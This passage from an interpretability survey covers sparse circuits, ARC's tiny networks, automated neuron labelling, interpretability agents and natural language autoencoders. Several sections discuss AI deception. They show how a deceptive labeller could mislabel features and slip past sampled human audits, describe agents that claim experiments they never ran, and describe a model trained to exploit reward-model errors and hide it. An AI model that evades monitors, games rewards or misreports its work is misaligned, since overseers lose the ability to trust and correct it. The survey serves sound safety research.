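The researchers' diagram shows the whole circuit, which has 12 parts and 9 connections. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao compares such circuits with the one for names. That circuit has two dozen heads, each with 64 channels (single numbers that a head reads or copies). A sparse circuit for a task of roughly similar complexity needs about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao admits that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained its models to be readable, while Wang and colleagues had to work with an existing model.

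A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding tokens, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. For example, if the threshold is 0.15, one open bracket among 10 tokens gives an average of 0.1, which indicates a flat list, and two give 0.2, which indicates a nested one. But two open brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested the complete model on long lists, and it made this mistake. They also caused errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists misled dense models of similar ability too. The researchers had used the explanation to predict an error they had not yet seen, which is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

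The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. Some of these parts also respond to other things elsewhere in the training text. The six main channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing its task in advance. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have that knowledge.

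*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), by another group, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could each be explained, a far larger share than in dense models. The tests included the OpenAI team's coding model and, for comparison, Pythia-70m, a small dense model. This extends the evidence beyond a few chosen circuits, though the rest of the weights remain unexplained.

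### Linking a sparse model to an ordinary one

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They instead propose training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one and using it to explain what the dense model does.

The researchers connect the dense model and the sparse model through bridges, one before each attention layer and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates back. During training, the researchers run hybrids that start in one model and switch to the other partway through. They adjust the sparse model and the bridges until the hybrids predict text much as the dense model does. This is meant to make the sparse model compute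 the same things at the same stages as the dense model, which it wouldn't need to do if it only had to match the dense model's output.

In the first test, which used the quotation task and a dense model with four layers, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they set the channel for quotation mark type to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to translate that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second test, they tried to make the dense model treat `return True` like `while True`, which needs a colon after it. The dense model became more likely to produce a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

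These tests show that a bridge can carry a concept between the sparse and dense models, but not that the sparse circuit captures everything the dense model uses for the task. A bridge has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder and can lose information in the same way. Covering all of a frontier model's abilities would take far too much computation, so Gao and colleagues propose training a bridged model only on texts about something important, such as deception or refusal. That could take much less computation, but someone has to choose the texts, and the bridged model might not cover deception that appears only in situations those texts leave out.

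They also suggest building a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020. Researchers could learn from these what to look for in larger systems if sparse and dense models develop similar circuits, and the bracket mistake is some evidence that they do. Gao also considers other methods promising that split a dense model's existing weights into simple components, which would avoid training a new model.

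### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

Sparse circuits explain selected tasks, whereas the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an explanation of everything a network does. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks to try this on. Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

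For ARC, explaining a network means calculating its accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. The easier of ARC's two standards requires the estimate to be at least as close to the true accuracy as random sampling would get with the same amount of computation. The stricter one requires the explanation to rely on no more surprising facts than training needed to select the network, because an explanation that relies on more is closer to a list of coincidences.

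The network for two numbers has 10 parameters. It reads the numbers one at a time and keeps two hidden values, $h$, which it updates after each number $x_t$:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}(W h_t + v x_t)$$

ARC used its analysis of the trained network to write a perfect version by hand. In that version, $v = (1, -1)$, and each hidden value subtracts its own previous value and adds the other's. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the hidden values start at (0, 0) and become (3, 0) after the first number. After the second they are ReLU(−3 + 1, 3 − 1), which is (0, 2). The hidden values always end up as

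$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0), \qquad \text{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$$

Only one of them can be positive, and the positive one shows which number is larger. The trained network works in nearly the same way, but its weights don't balance exactly. ARC calculated from the imbalance that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. Measuring such a rare error by sampling would take tens of thousands of tries.

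ARC thinks it more or less understands the three-number network, which has 32 parameters. The next network ARC studied closely reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. Checking every combination of active and inactive neurons worked for the two-number network, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps.

ARC explained five of the 16 neurons. They track the largest number so far, either counting or leaving out certain recent numbers. This helps find the second-largest number, because the maximum changes only if the largest number is left out. In the list 4, 9, 7, the maximum is 9 if you leave out the 4 or the 7, but 7 if you leave out the 9, so 7 is the second-largest. With this idea, ARC built a network by hand with 22 hidden neurons that is right 99 per cent of the time. But most of the other 11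 neurons in the trained network are more densely connected, and small errors in the description build up. ARC could not calculate the 95.3 per cent from what it knew.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 per cent | More or less complete |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 per cent | Partial, with no adequate estimate of accuracy |

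ARC challenged other researchers to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. Volunteers have since described more of its neurons. But in August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (Hilton, 2026) still said that matching sampling on such networks can be "surprisingly difficult to achieve".

There has been more progress on networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the activations in a random network are distributed, one layer at a time, without running any inputs through it. They keep track of the averages, of how the activations vary together, and of further corrections. For a network with $n$ neurons per layer and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the computation needed grows as

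$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2} \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ for sampling}$$

when the depth is fixed and the target error is small enough. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. The advantage was greater for rare outputs. That matters for safety, because sampling would need millions of tries to see a failure that happens once in a million.

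ARC hopes to extend these methods to trained networks by adapting them at each step of training. But ARC writes that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and in 2026 it started a public contest to improve them. *Predicting a network without running*, by the contestant jamesrahenry, reports that sampling stayed ahead of purely analytic methods in the contest's first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. The contestant's own tests suggest that analytic methods can handle more layers when the layers are wider. Language models have wide layers, but training gives them structure that random networks lack.

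ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain the small networks trained on them. This argument is convincing for complete explanations, but detecting deception may require much less. Very small networks may be unusually hard to read for their size. ARC's clear solution uses 22 hidden neurons, so the trained network, which has only 16, can't implement it neuron for neuron. A larger network might have room for a cleaner method.

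Whether large models can ever be explained completely depends on how the work of explaining them grows with their size. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director bets that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it to do it. If so, computers could search for explanations as they now search for weights. The director puts the chance that this bet is right at less than 50 per cent, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

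### Other readable designs

Barez and colleagues list several other ways to build readability into a network from the start. Feature-sparse training pushes a model to keep most of its activations at zero, which limits how much it can represent at once. It also doesn't guarantee that neurons will have clear meanings, since Bricken and colleagues found that neurons stayed polysemantic in networks without superposition.

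In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tried a different activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

If two neurons receive 4 and 0, the first outputs about 3.9. If both receive 4, each outputs 2. Spreading a concept over several neurons therefore weakens the signal, so training favours using a single neuron. More neurons then had clear meanings, but the models predicted text less well until the researchers added a normalisation step. That step can amplify weak activations again, so some concepts may have become harder to find.

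Kolmogorov-Arnold networks replace the single weight on each connection with a learned curve, and each unit adds up the results:

$$y_j = \sum_i \phi_{ji}(x_i)$$

A person can plot every curve in a small Kolmogorov–Arnold network and sometimes recognise a familiar function. For example, a small network could multiply two numbers using only sums and squares, because $xy = \tfrac{1}{4}\big((x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big)$. This approach suits scientific problems with short formulas, but a language model would have far too many curves for anyone to inspect. "KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks" (2024) reported that training was usually about ten times slower than for an ordinary network with the same number of parameters.

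Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 is the main evidence that a network can be more readable without performing worse. If ordinary architectural improvements have the same effect on language models, those models could become more readable even if developers only aim to make them learn better. But Cammarata judged the meanings of neurons in an image model, while Gao and colleagues measured how many connections a behaviour needs. A network with readable neurons may still need large circuits.

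### How far off a competitive readable model is

A readable design would be a revolutionary advance if developers could use it for their most capable models without giving up much performance. Sparse training takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense training, so a sparse version of a model that cost $10 million to train would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and each answer would also cost more. Even after a tenfold reduction, sparse training would still take 10 to 100 times as much computation as dense training.

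Gao and colleagues have also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models readable. The largest open models have trillions of parameters, more than ten thousand times as many. When they made a sparse model larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it became both more capable and more readable. But this improvement takes a lot of computation, because current hardware and training methods still process the weights that are zero.

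They see several ways to make their sparse models more efficient. Better training could make use of the many neurons that never become active. Software that skips the zero weights would also help, and combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts might too. But they think networks with zeros scattered freely through their weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones. They think a readable model would need a different design to compete, perhaps one that arranges its few connections to suit the hardware.

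Even if sparse models cost less, their circuits for difficult tasks might still be unreadable. In the sparse models, the concepts involved in more complex tasks were already spread over several parts that also did other work. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and think people may need AI systems to make sense of them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

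## Automated labelling and research by AI agents

Several arguments for pessimism assume that humans do the interpreting. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit in their sparse models, and at that rate nobody would ever finish a large network. AI systems can work in parallel and without breaks. Using them counts as steady improvement because it needs no new kind of technique. Whether they remove the limit depends on how good their explanations are and whether anyone can assess them.

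### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, introduced the usual method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) and Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain how it worked:

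1. The researchers ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts with the strongest activations.
2. GPT-4 read the five excerpts with the activations beside the tokens, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. GPT-4, given only the description, predicted the neuron's activation at each token of a test text.
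4. A program compared the predictions with the real activations.

The score is usually the correlation between the two. If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted one, and the bars mark averages, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron's activations are 6 on "Dallas", 2 on "Houston", and 0 on "Paris" and "the". GPT-4 predicts 4, 4, 0 and 0 from the description "cities in Texas". The score is 0.82, even though the description leaves out that the neuron responds three times as strongly to Dallas as to Houston.

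Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, which measures the effect on the model. They put the predicted activations into GPT-2 XL and measured how far its next-token probabilities moved from their normal values. They then did the same with the neuron fixed at its average activation. If $D$ is the average change in the probabilities,

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{predicted}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

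On the stricter score, a perfect description gets 1 and one that is no better than a constant gets 0. This score takes much more computation than the correlation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which tracked the stricter score reasonably well. They also worried that GPT-4 might write descriptions that only another copy of GPT-4 could use. To check, they asked people to compare descriptions, and people preferred the ones with higher scores.

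### Low scores in 2023, and what changed

The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data. A correlation of 0.15 means the predictions account for about 2 per cent of the variation in a neuron's activity. OpenAI reported when it announced the project that just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. The 1.7 per cent that Cammarata now quotes comes from the most generous way of counting.

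People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did, but theirs also predicted the activations poorly, so more human labour would not have solved this. Some neurons may have no short description. The team got higher scores by searching for directions in the activations instead of scoring individual neurons. They started from random directions in layer 10 and repeatedly adjusted them to raise the score. The resulting directions averaged 0.72, compared with 0.15 for that layer's neurons. The search optimised the score directly, so part of the gain may come from directions that are easy to describe but that the model hardly uses.

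Scores rose slowly when the team used a stronger model to write the descriptions, but fell sharply when the team described the neurons of a larger model. If both trends had continued, scores would have fallen with each generation of models, even as the models writing the descriptions improved.

Researchers have since changed almost every part of the method. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, marks the important words in each excerpt instead of listing an activation for every token, as the 2023 prompts did. Many teams label the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Others let the labeller run experiments, as Goodfire did with the agents whose descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching off a neuron. The model Goodfire studied has more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. The two projects used different scores, so their results cannot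 be compared directly, but Goodfire's result is good evidence that a model's size alone does not prevent successful labelling.

A more basic weakness of the 2023 labels was that they described only what activates a neuron, not what effect the neuron has. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be making the model capitalise the next word or could be counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons were active on all the texts that fitted their descriptions and on no others, and whether changing a neuron changed how the model handled the concept described. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no such effect.

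### What it costs to label a large model

Google's largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) puts the cost of one description at about $0.0002 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and about $0.003 with the larger GPT-4o. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50, or $0.09 each.

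| Work on each neuron | Cost per neuron | Cost for 1.3 million neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Description by GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $260 |
| Description by GPT-4o | $0.003 | $3,900 |
| Description and score | $0.09 | $120,000 |

Even the highest of these is a small sum for an AI company. Labelling and scoring a model with 40 times as many neurons would cost about $5 million. Agents that run several rounds of experiments would cost more, but doubling the number of neurons would still only double the total. Scoring accounted for $45 of the $50 spent on the 540 features, so checking the labels cost nine times as much as writing them.

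The sums change once researchers want to know what neurons do together. The number of pairs among $n$ neurons is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which for 1.3 million neurons is about 850 billion. At $0.09 each, describing and scoring every pair would cost about $76 billion. There are nearly 400,000 trillion groups of three, and at the lowest price in the table they would cost more than $70 trillion. Doubling the number of neurons doubles the labels, but it multiplies the pairs by four and the groups of three by eight.

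The number of routes through the network grows even faster. If 10 neurons matter in each of 12 layers, a signal that passes through one of them per layer can take $10^{12}$ routes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) lists this rapid growth in routes as a limitation of tracing information through deep networks.

Researchers don't need to examine every pair of neurons, because most neurons have almost no effect on one another. They can use gradients to estimate which connections matter before they spend money on experiments. Naseem rates this approach as efficient but less precise than changing the activations directly. That trade-off is sensible for explaining common behaviour but riskier in a search for a hidden flaw, since researchers will probably skip a combination that rarely matters.

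*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues that danger usually lies in combinations of features. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a system that plans violence or to one that recognises weapons in photographs. A model's awareness of its own situation might consist of features for the date, its location and what its users want. Each feature is harmless on its own, and a model without them would be less useful. A complete set of labels would still help an agent investigate a suspicious answer, because it could look up the features involved instead of starting from nothing.

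### Agents that propose, test and revise

Some systems built in 2026 do more of a researcher's job. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, which looks for relevant features and then explains them. To test each explanation, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the texts through the model, scores the explanation on seven measures, and revises the explanation where it scored worst.

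The first description of one feature in a Gemma 2 model was "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting", but the agent's tests showed that the feature responded to informal French. For another feature, explanations about computer code and about medical research did similarly well, so the agent reported that the feature had no single meaning.

The overall scores are less convincing than these cases. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the first description with up to four revised ones and counted how often a revised one scored highest. This happened for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would score highest 80 per cent of the time by chance. The agent also wrote the test texts and revised its descriptions to do better on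 the same measures. A fairer test would compare the first description with only the final one, on texts the agent had not written.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent called HyVE on 84 small transformers. Other researchers had trained these to follow known programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so HyVE's explanations could be compared with correct answers. HyVE received each transformer's circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs, and had to explain each of the 163 parts and work out the task. For each part, it recorded activations, proposed a role, and tested the proposal by changing the part's output. If the test failed, it could propose another role, up to three in all.

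| Model running the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There were only five types of role, and always choosing the most common would have been right 44 per cent of the time, so the descriptions are the better measure. Even the best models were far from reliable. The agents' first ideas nearly always followed from what they had observed. They went wrong when testing those ideas, by planning experiments that checked only part of the claim or writing code that crashed. GPT-5.4 planned the best experiments, but only about half of its code ran.

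Khan and colleagues then had three of the models explain a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human judges rated Claude's explanations correct for 8 of the circuit's 10 parts and GPT-5.4's for 6. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the small networks, got 1 right and 7 wrong. Its explanations often treated a part as causing the answer when the part's output only correlated with it. Ten parts is a small sample, but a reversal this large suggests that doing well on a benchmark is not enough reason to trust an agent on a real model.

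An agent can also reach the right answer without doing the research. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, it identified as many as HyVE did when both used the same model. But it changed something inside the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

Testing agents on published circuits adds another problem, because the agent may have read the answer during training. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six analyses from the literature to reproduce, including the circuit for choosing the right name in GPT-2 small. The agent used its tools an average of 14 times per circuit component, and its explanations often matched those of the human experts. But the explanations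 Claude wrote in a single pass from a fixed set of results were about as good. When the researchers simply asked Claude about the name circuit, it listed the attention heads and their functions from memory.

This would have been hard to notice from the agent's notes, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task and mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary. To test whether Claude used its experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with scrambled ones. Its accuracy barely changed until more than 70 per cent of the mixture was scrambled, then fell sharply. So Claude did use the results, although memory may have helped it stay accurate when moderate amounts were scrambled.

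The human answers were not entirely reliable either. One published analysis described a head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Across 150 ordinary texts, the head gave that token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that doesn't need an expert. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They used the size of the change as the distance between two heads, and scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads were closer to their own group than to others. For the name circuit, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. The agent found some real structure, but less than the experts did. The test can show that two heads belong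 together but not what they do, so a false description of a well-chosen group would pass.

### Who checks the labels

*Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) gives the example of a family doctor using a medical model, where a good explanation lets the doctor notice that something is wrong. No person can check explanations of a million neurons this way, so other software has to check them first.

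Different people make different errors when they label features, but a single AI labeller that fails to recognise sarcasm will mislabel every feature about sarcasm, and a second copy checking the labels will approve them. Barez and colleagues warn that automated systems can spread such errors across everything they analyse. Using labellers from different companies would help less if large models converge on similar representations, because they may then make similar mistakes too.

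Agents also describe their work too favourably. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* presents MechEvalAgent, which checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The checks caught agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. The speaker thinks automation will advance the field only if evaluation is partly automated too, but says nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

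People disagree about whether a weaker model can label a stronger one. In *New OpenAI paper*, a forum discussion of the 2023 work, one commenter thought that interpreting a model takes a larger model, which would mean that the strongest system at any time could not be interpreted. Another replied that the labeller only has to be capable enough to give useful descriptions. The 2023 project is only weak evidence for the second view, because the labeller, GPT-4, was far stronger than the model it labelled, GPT-2 XL. But labelling a neuron is a much smaller task than doing everything the model does, so a weaker model might still manage it.

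When the stronger model has a concept that the weaker labeller lacks, the labeller's description will predict the activations badly, and researchers can use the low score to find the problem. Missing a neuron's rare function, such as responding to a secret trigger phrase, is more dangerous, because a label that describes only the main function will still get a high score.

A labeller as strong as the system it reads avoids some of these gaps, but it may share the flaw auditors are looking for. Suppose a company uses its newest model to label another from the same family, and both have learned in training to hide signs of deception. The labeller could label a feature for misleading the user "polite explanations". If a third model from the family predicts the feature's activations from that label, it might associate the phrase with misleading the user and predict them well, giving the false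 label a high score. People using the same label would fail to predict the activations. Barez and colleagues describe systems in which AI agents check one another's explanations for deception, but they rate automated interpretability's robustness to deception as low.

### Guardrails

Barez and colleagues propose five layers of protection. For the first, human experts review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5 per cent, without knowing which ones the software has already flagged or approved. The arithmetic favours this against widespread errors. If $k$ labels are false and the experts recognise every false label they see, the chance of finding at least one is

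$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If 100 of a million labels are false, a random check of 5 per cent has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 10 are false, the chance falls to 40 per cent, so a deceptive labeller that changed only the few labels that mattered would probably escape detection. For the largest Gemma 3 model, 5 per cent of the labels is 65,000. Checking them at five minutes each would take one person more than two and a half years of full-time work, so human labour again limits how well anyone can check.

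In the next layer of checks, the system automatically explains the same feature several times, using different settings or models, and sends explanations that disagree to a person. It also tests some explanations by changing activations. Comparing explanations would catch a labeller that guesses, but only the activation tests could expose one that makes the same mistake every time.

Auditors also run adversarial tests, in which they build features with misleading activation patterns and check whether the labeller mislabels them. This is the best protection against a shared flaw, because the auditors know the right answer. But the tests only cover the ways auditors can imagine a real system misleading them.

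The fourth layer requires the system to state its confidence and to report its error rate on features that people already understand. These features are probably easier than average, and Haklay and colleagues' experience suggests that the labeller may have memorised the published ones, so the measured error rate would be too low. Finally, regulators should treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until a person or an experiment has confirmed it, and have the work redone whenever a developer retrains the model.

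People would set the goals, decide what counts as a worrying finding, investigate failures and draw the conclusions, while software would do the searching and write the first drafts. This division of work is sensible for today's models. But if a finding depends on thousands of interacting features, people will have to draw their conclusions from a summary written by the software they are supposed to be checking.

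### The case for faster progress

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that AI systems are likely to make safety-relevant progress in interpretability before they do in most other alignment work, because software can check the results. An agent that invents a new kind of autoencoder can train it, measure how well its features predict activations, and try again within hours. Research on whether a system would seek power has no comparable score. The essay limits its claim to problems with well-specified objectives, such as predicting a neuron's activation, which excludes problems like finding out whether a model is hiding anything.

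Recent experience with agents supports the claim for the first kind of problem. Many of HyVE's failures were ordinary programming errors, such as tables of numbers with the wrong shape, and the models that made them are all older than GPT-6 Astra. Models that program better will make fewer such errors. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks that Gemini identified fell from 83 to 69 per cent, so agents that can finish their experiments should produce better explanations. The agents also commonly planned experiments that checked only part of a claim. Better programming will not fix this, because such an experiment can run without errors and still prove little.

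Scores can also rise without any gain in understanding. Barez and colleagues warn that this could happen in a loop where AI systems improve the models that then do the interpreting. Developers would need to keep some tests away from the agents, as they would a deception detector.

Better AI researchers will also build more capable models, which will need labels too. OpenAI hoped in 2023 that automated interpretability would keep up because it improves as AI does. Researchers could test this by running the same tests on each new generation of models, using the best labeller available at the time, and checking whether the share of each model they can explain rises or falls.

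## Translating a model's internal activity into text

Labels describe a network's parts one at a time, so someone still has to work out what thousands of labelled parts do together. Since 2024, researchers have been developing a more direct approach, in which a trained tool takes the activation at one point in a text and describes the activation's contents in ordinary language. Investigators don't have to break the network into parts first.

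### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA has two parts, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt to describe an activation taken from a single token and a single layer. Researchers insert the activation into the prompt in place of the list of numbers that would normally represent one token. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to recover the original activation from those paragraphs alone.

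Training makes the recovered activation as close as possible to the original:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2\big], \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the text that the verbaliser $V$ writes, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}}}$$

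where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{average}}$ is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If that guess has an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction has an error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of texts and activations, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely.

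The formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The text could become a code that only the two parts can decode, or the verbaliser could copy the model's input. Some early runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both parts on these guesses before reinforcement learning, then used a penalty to keep the verbaliser from drifting too far from the guesses' style. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the guesses and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

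The researchers also paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French to check whether they carried information in a private code. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested the NLAs on five tasks with known answers, in which a grader worked out facts from the explanations. Scores improved during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus NLA's score on classifying texts, for example, rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

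The Opus NLA reconstructed activations less accurately than the other two, but it did best on four of the five tests. This is mildly encouraging for larger models, though the training budgets differed, so the comparison isn't controlled. A language model that could read the original text would probably also have done well on every test. The scores therefore show that the explanations contain information, but not that getting it requires an NLA.

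An NLA is more useful when a model represents something it doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers used the NLA to generate explanations for 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, and counted a response as aware if any of the explanations referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding conversations, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

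Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tested the measure by making changes that should affect the belief. When they added a direction for being under evaluation to the model's activations, the measured rate of awareness rose on all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they subtracted the direction. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The measure therefore works for comparisons, but it can badly underestimate awareness. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because it was applied to only 50 tokens from a response of several thousand, and these usually didn't include the relevant passage.

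### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations described the user as a Russian speaker even at tokens before the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

They then examined five conversations in which the model had switched languages, each time to a different one. In each conversation, the explanations mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

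The researchers suspected faulty training data, in which someone had translated a prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and they later found such data. This is good evidence that the explanations had pointed in the right direction, because the search could easily have found nothing. The researchers still had to come up with the hypothesis themselves.

### An audit with and without the tool

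Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps an AI agent find a hidden flaw in a model. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Researchers first trained it on fabricated documents about an Oxford study that described 52 such errors. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

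The investigator was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the target knew about these errors and was exploiting them. It could always talk to the target, and the researchers varied its other tools.

| Training data the agent could search | Adding a sparse autoencoder | Adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable improvement | Agents could find the root cause |
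| All of it | No reliable improvement | Higher success rate |
| Pretraining data only | No reliable improvement | No benefit, because search alone worked well |

The first row matters most, since earlier successes at this task had depended on access to the training data. But the NLA didn't help agents find many more of the individual behaviours. The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias, and NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

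The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the flawed model, so its own weights contained knowledge of the fabricated study. It may have drawn on that knowledge as well as the activation. The answer would be useful to an auditor either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs can read activations accurately.

### Putting questions to an activation

Unlike an NLA, an activation oracle lets the user choose what the explanation is about. It takes one or more activations and a question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and answers in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) introduced this approach, which builds on LatentQA, a narrower method from 2024. The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words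 before or after an activation. Training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

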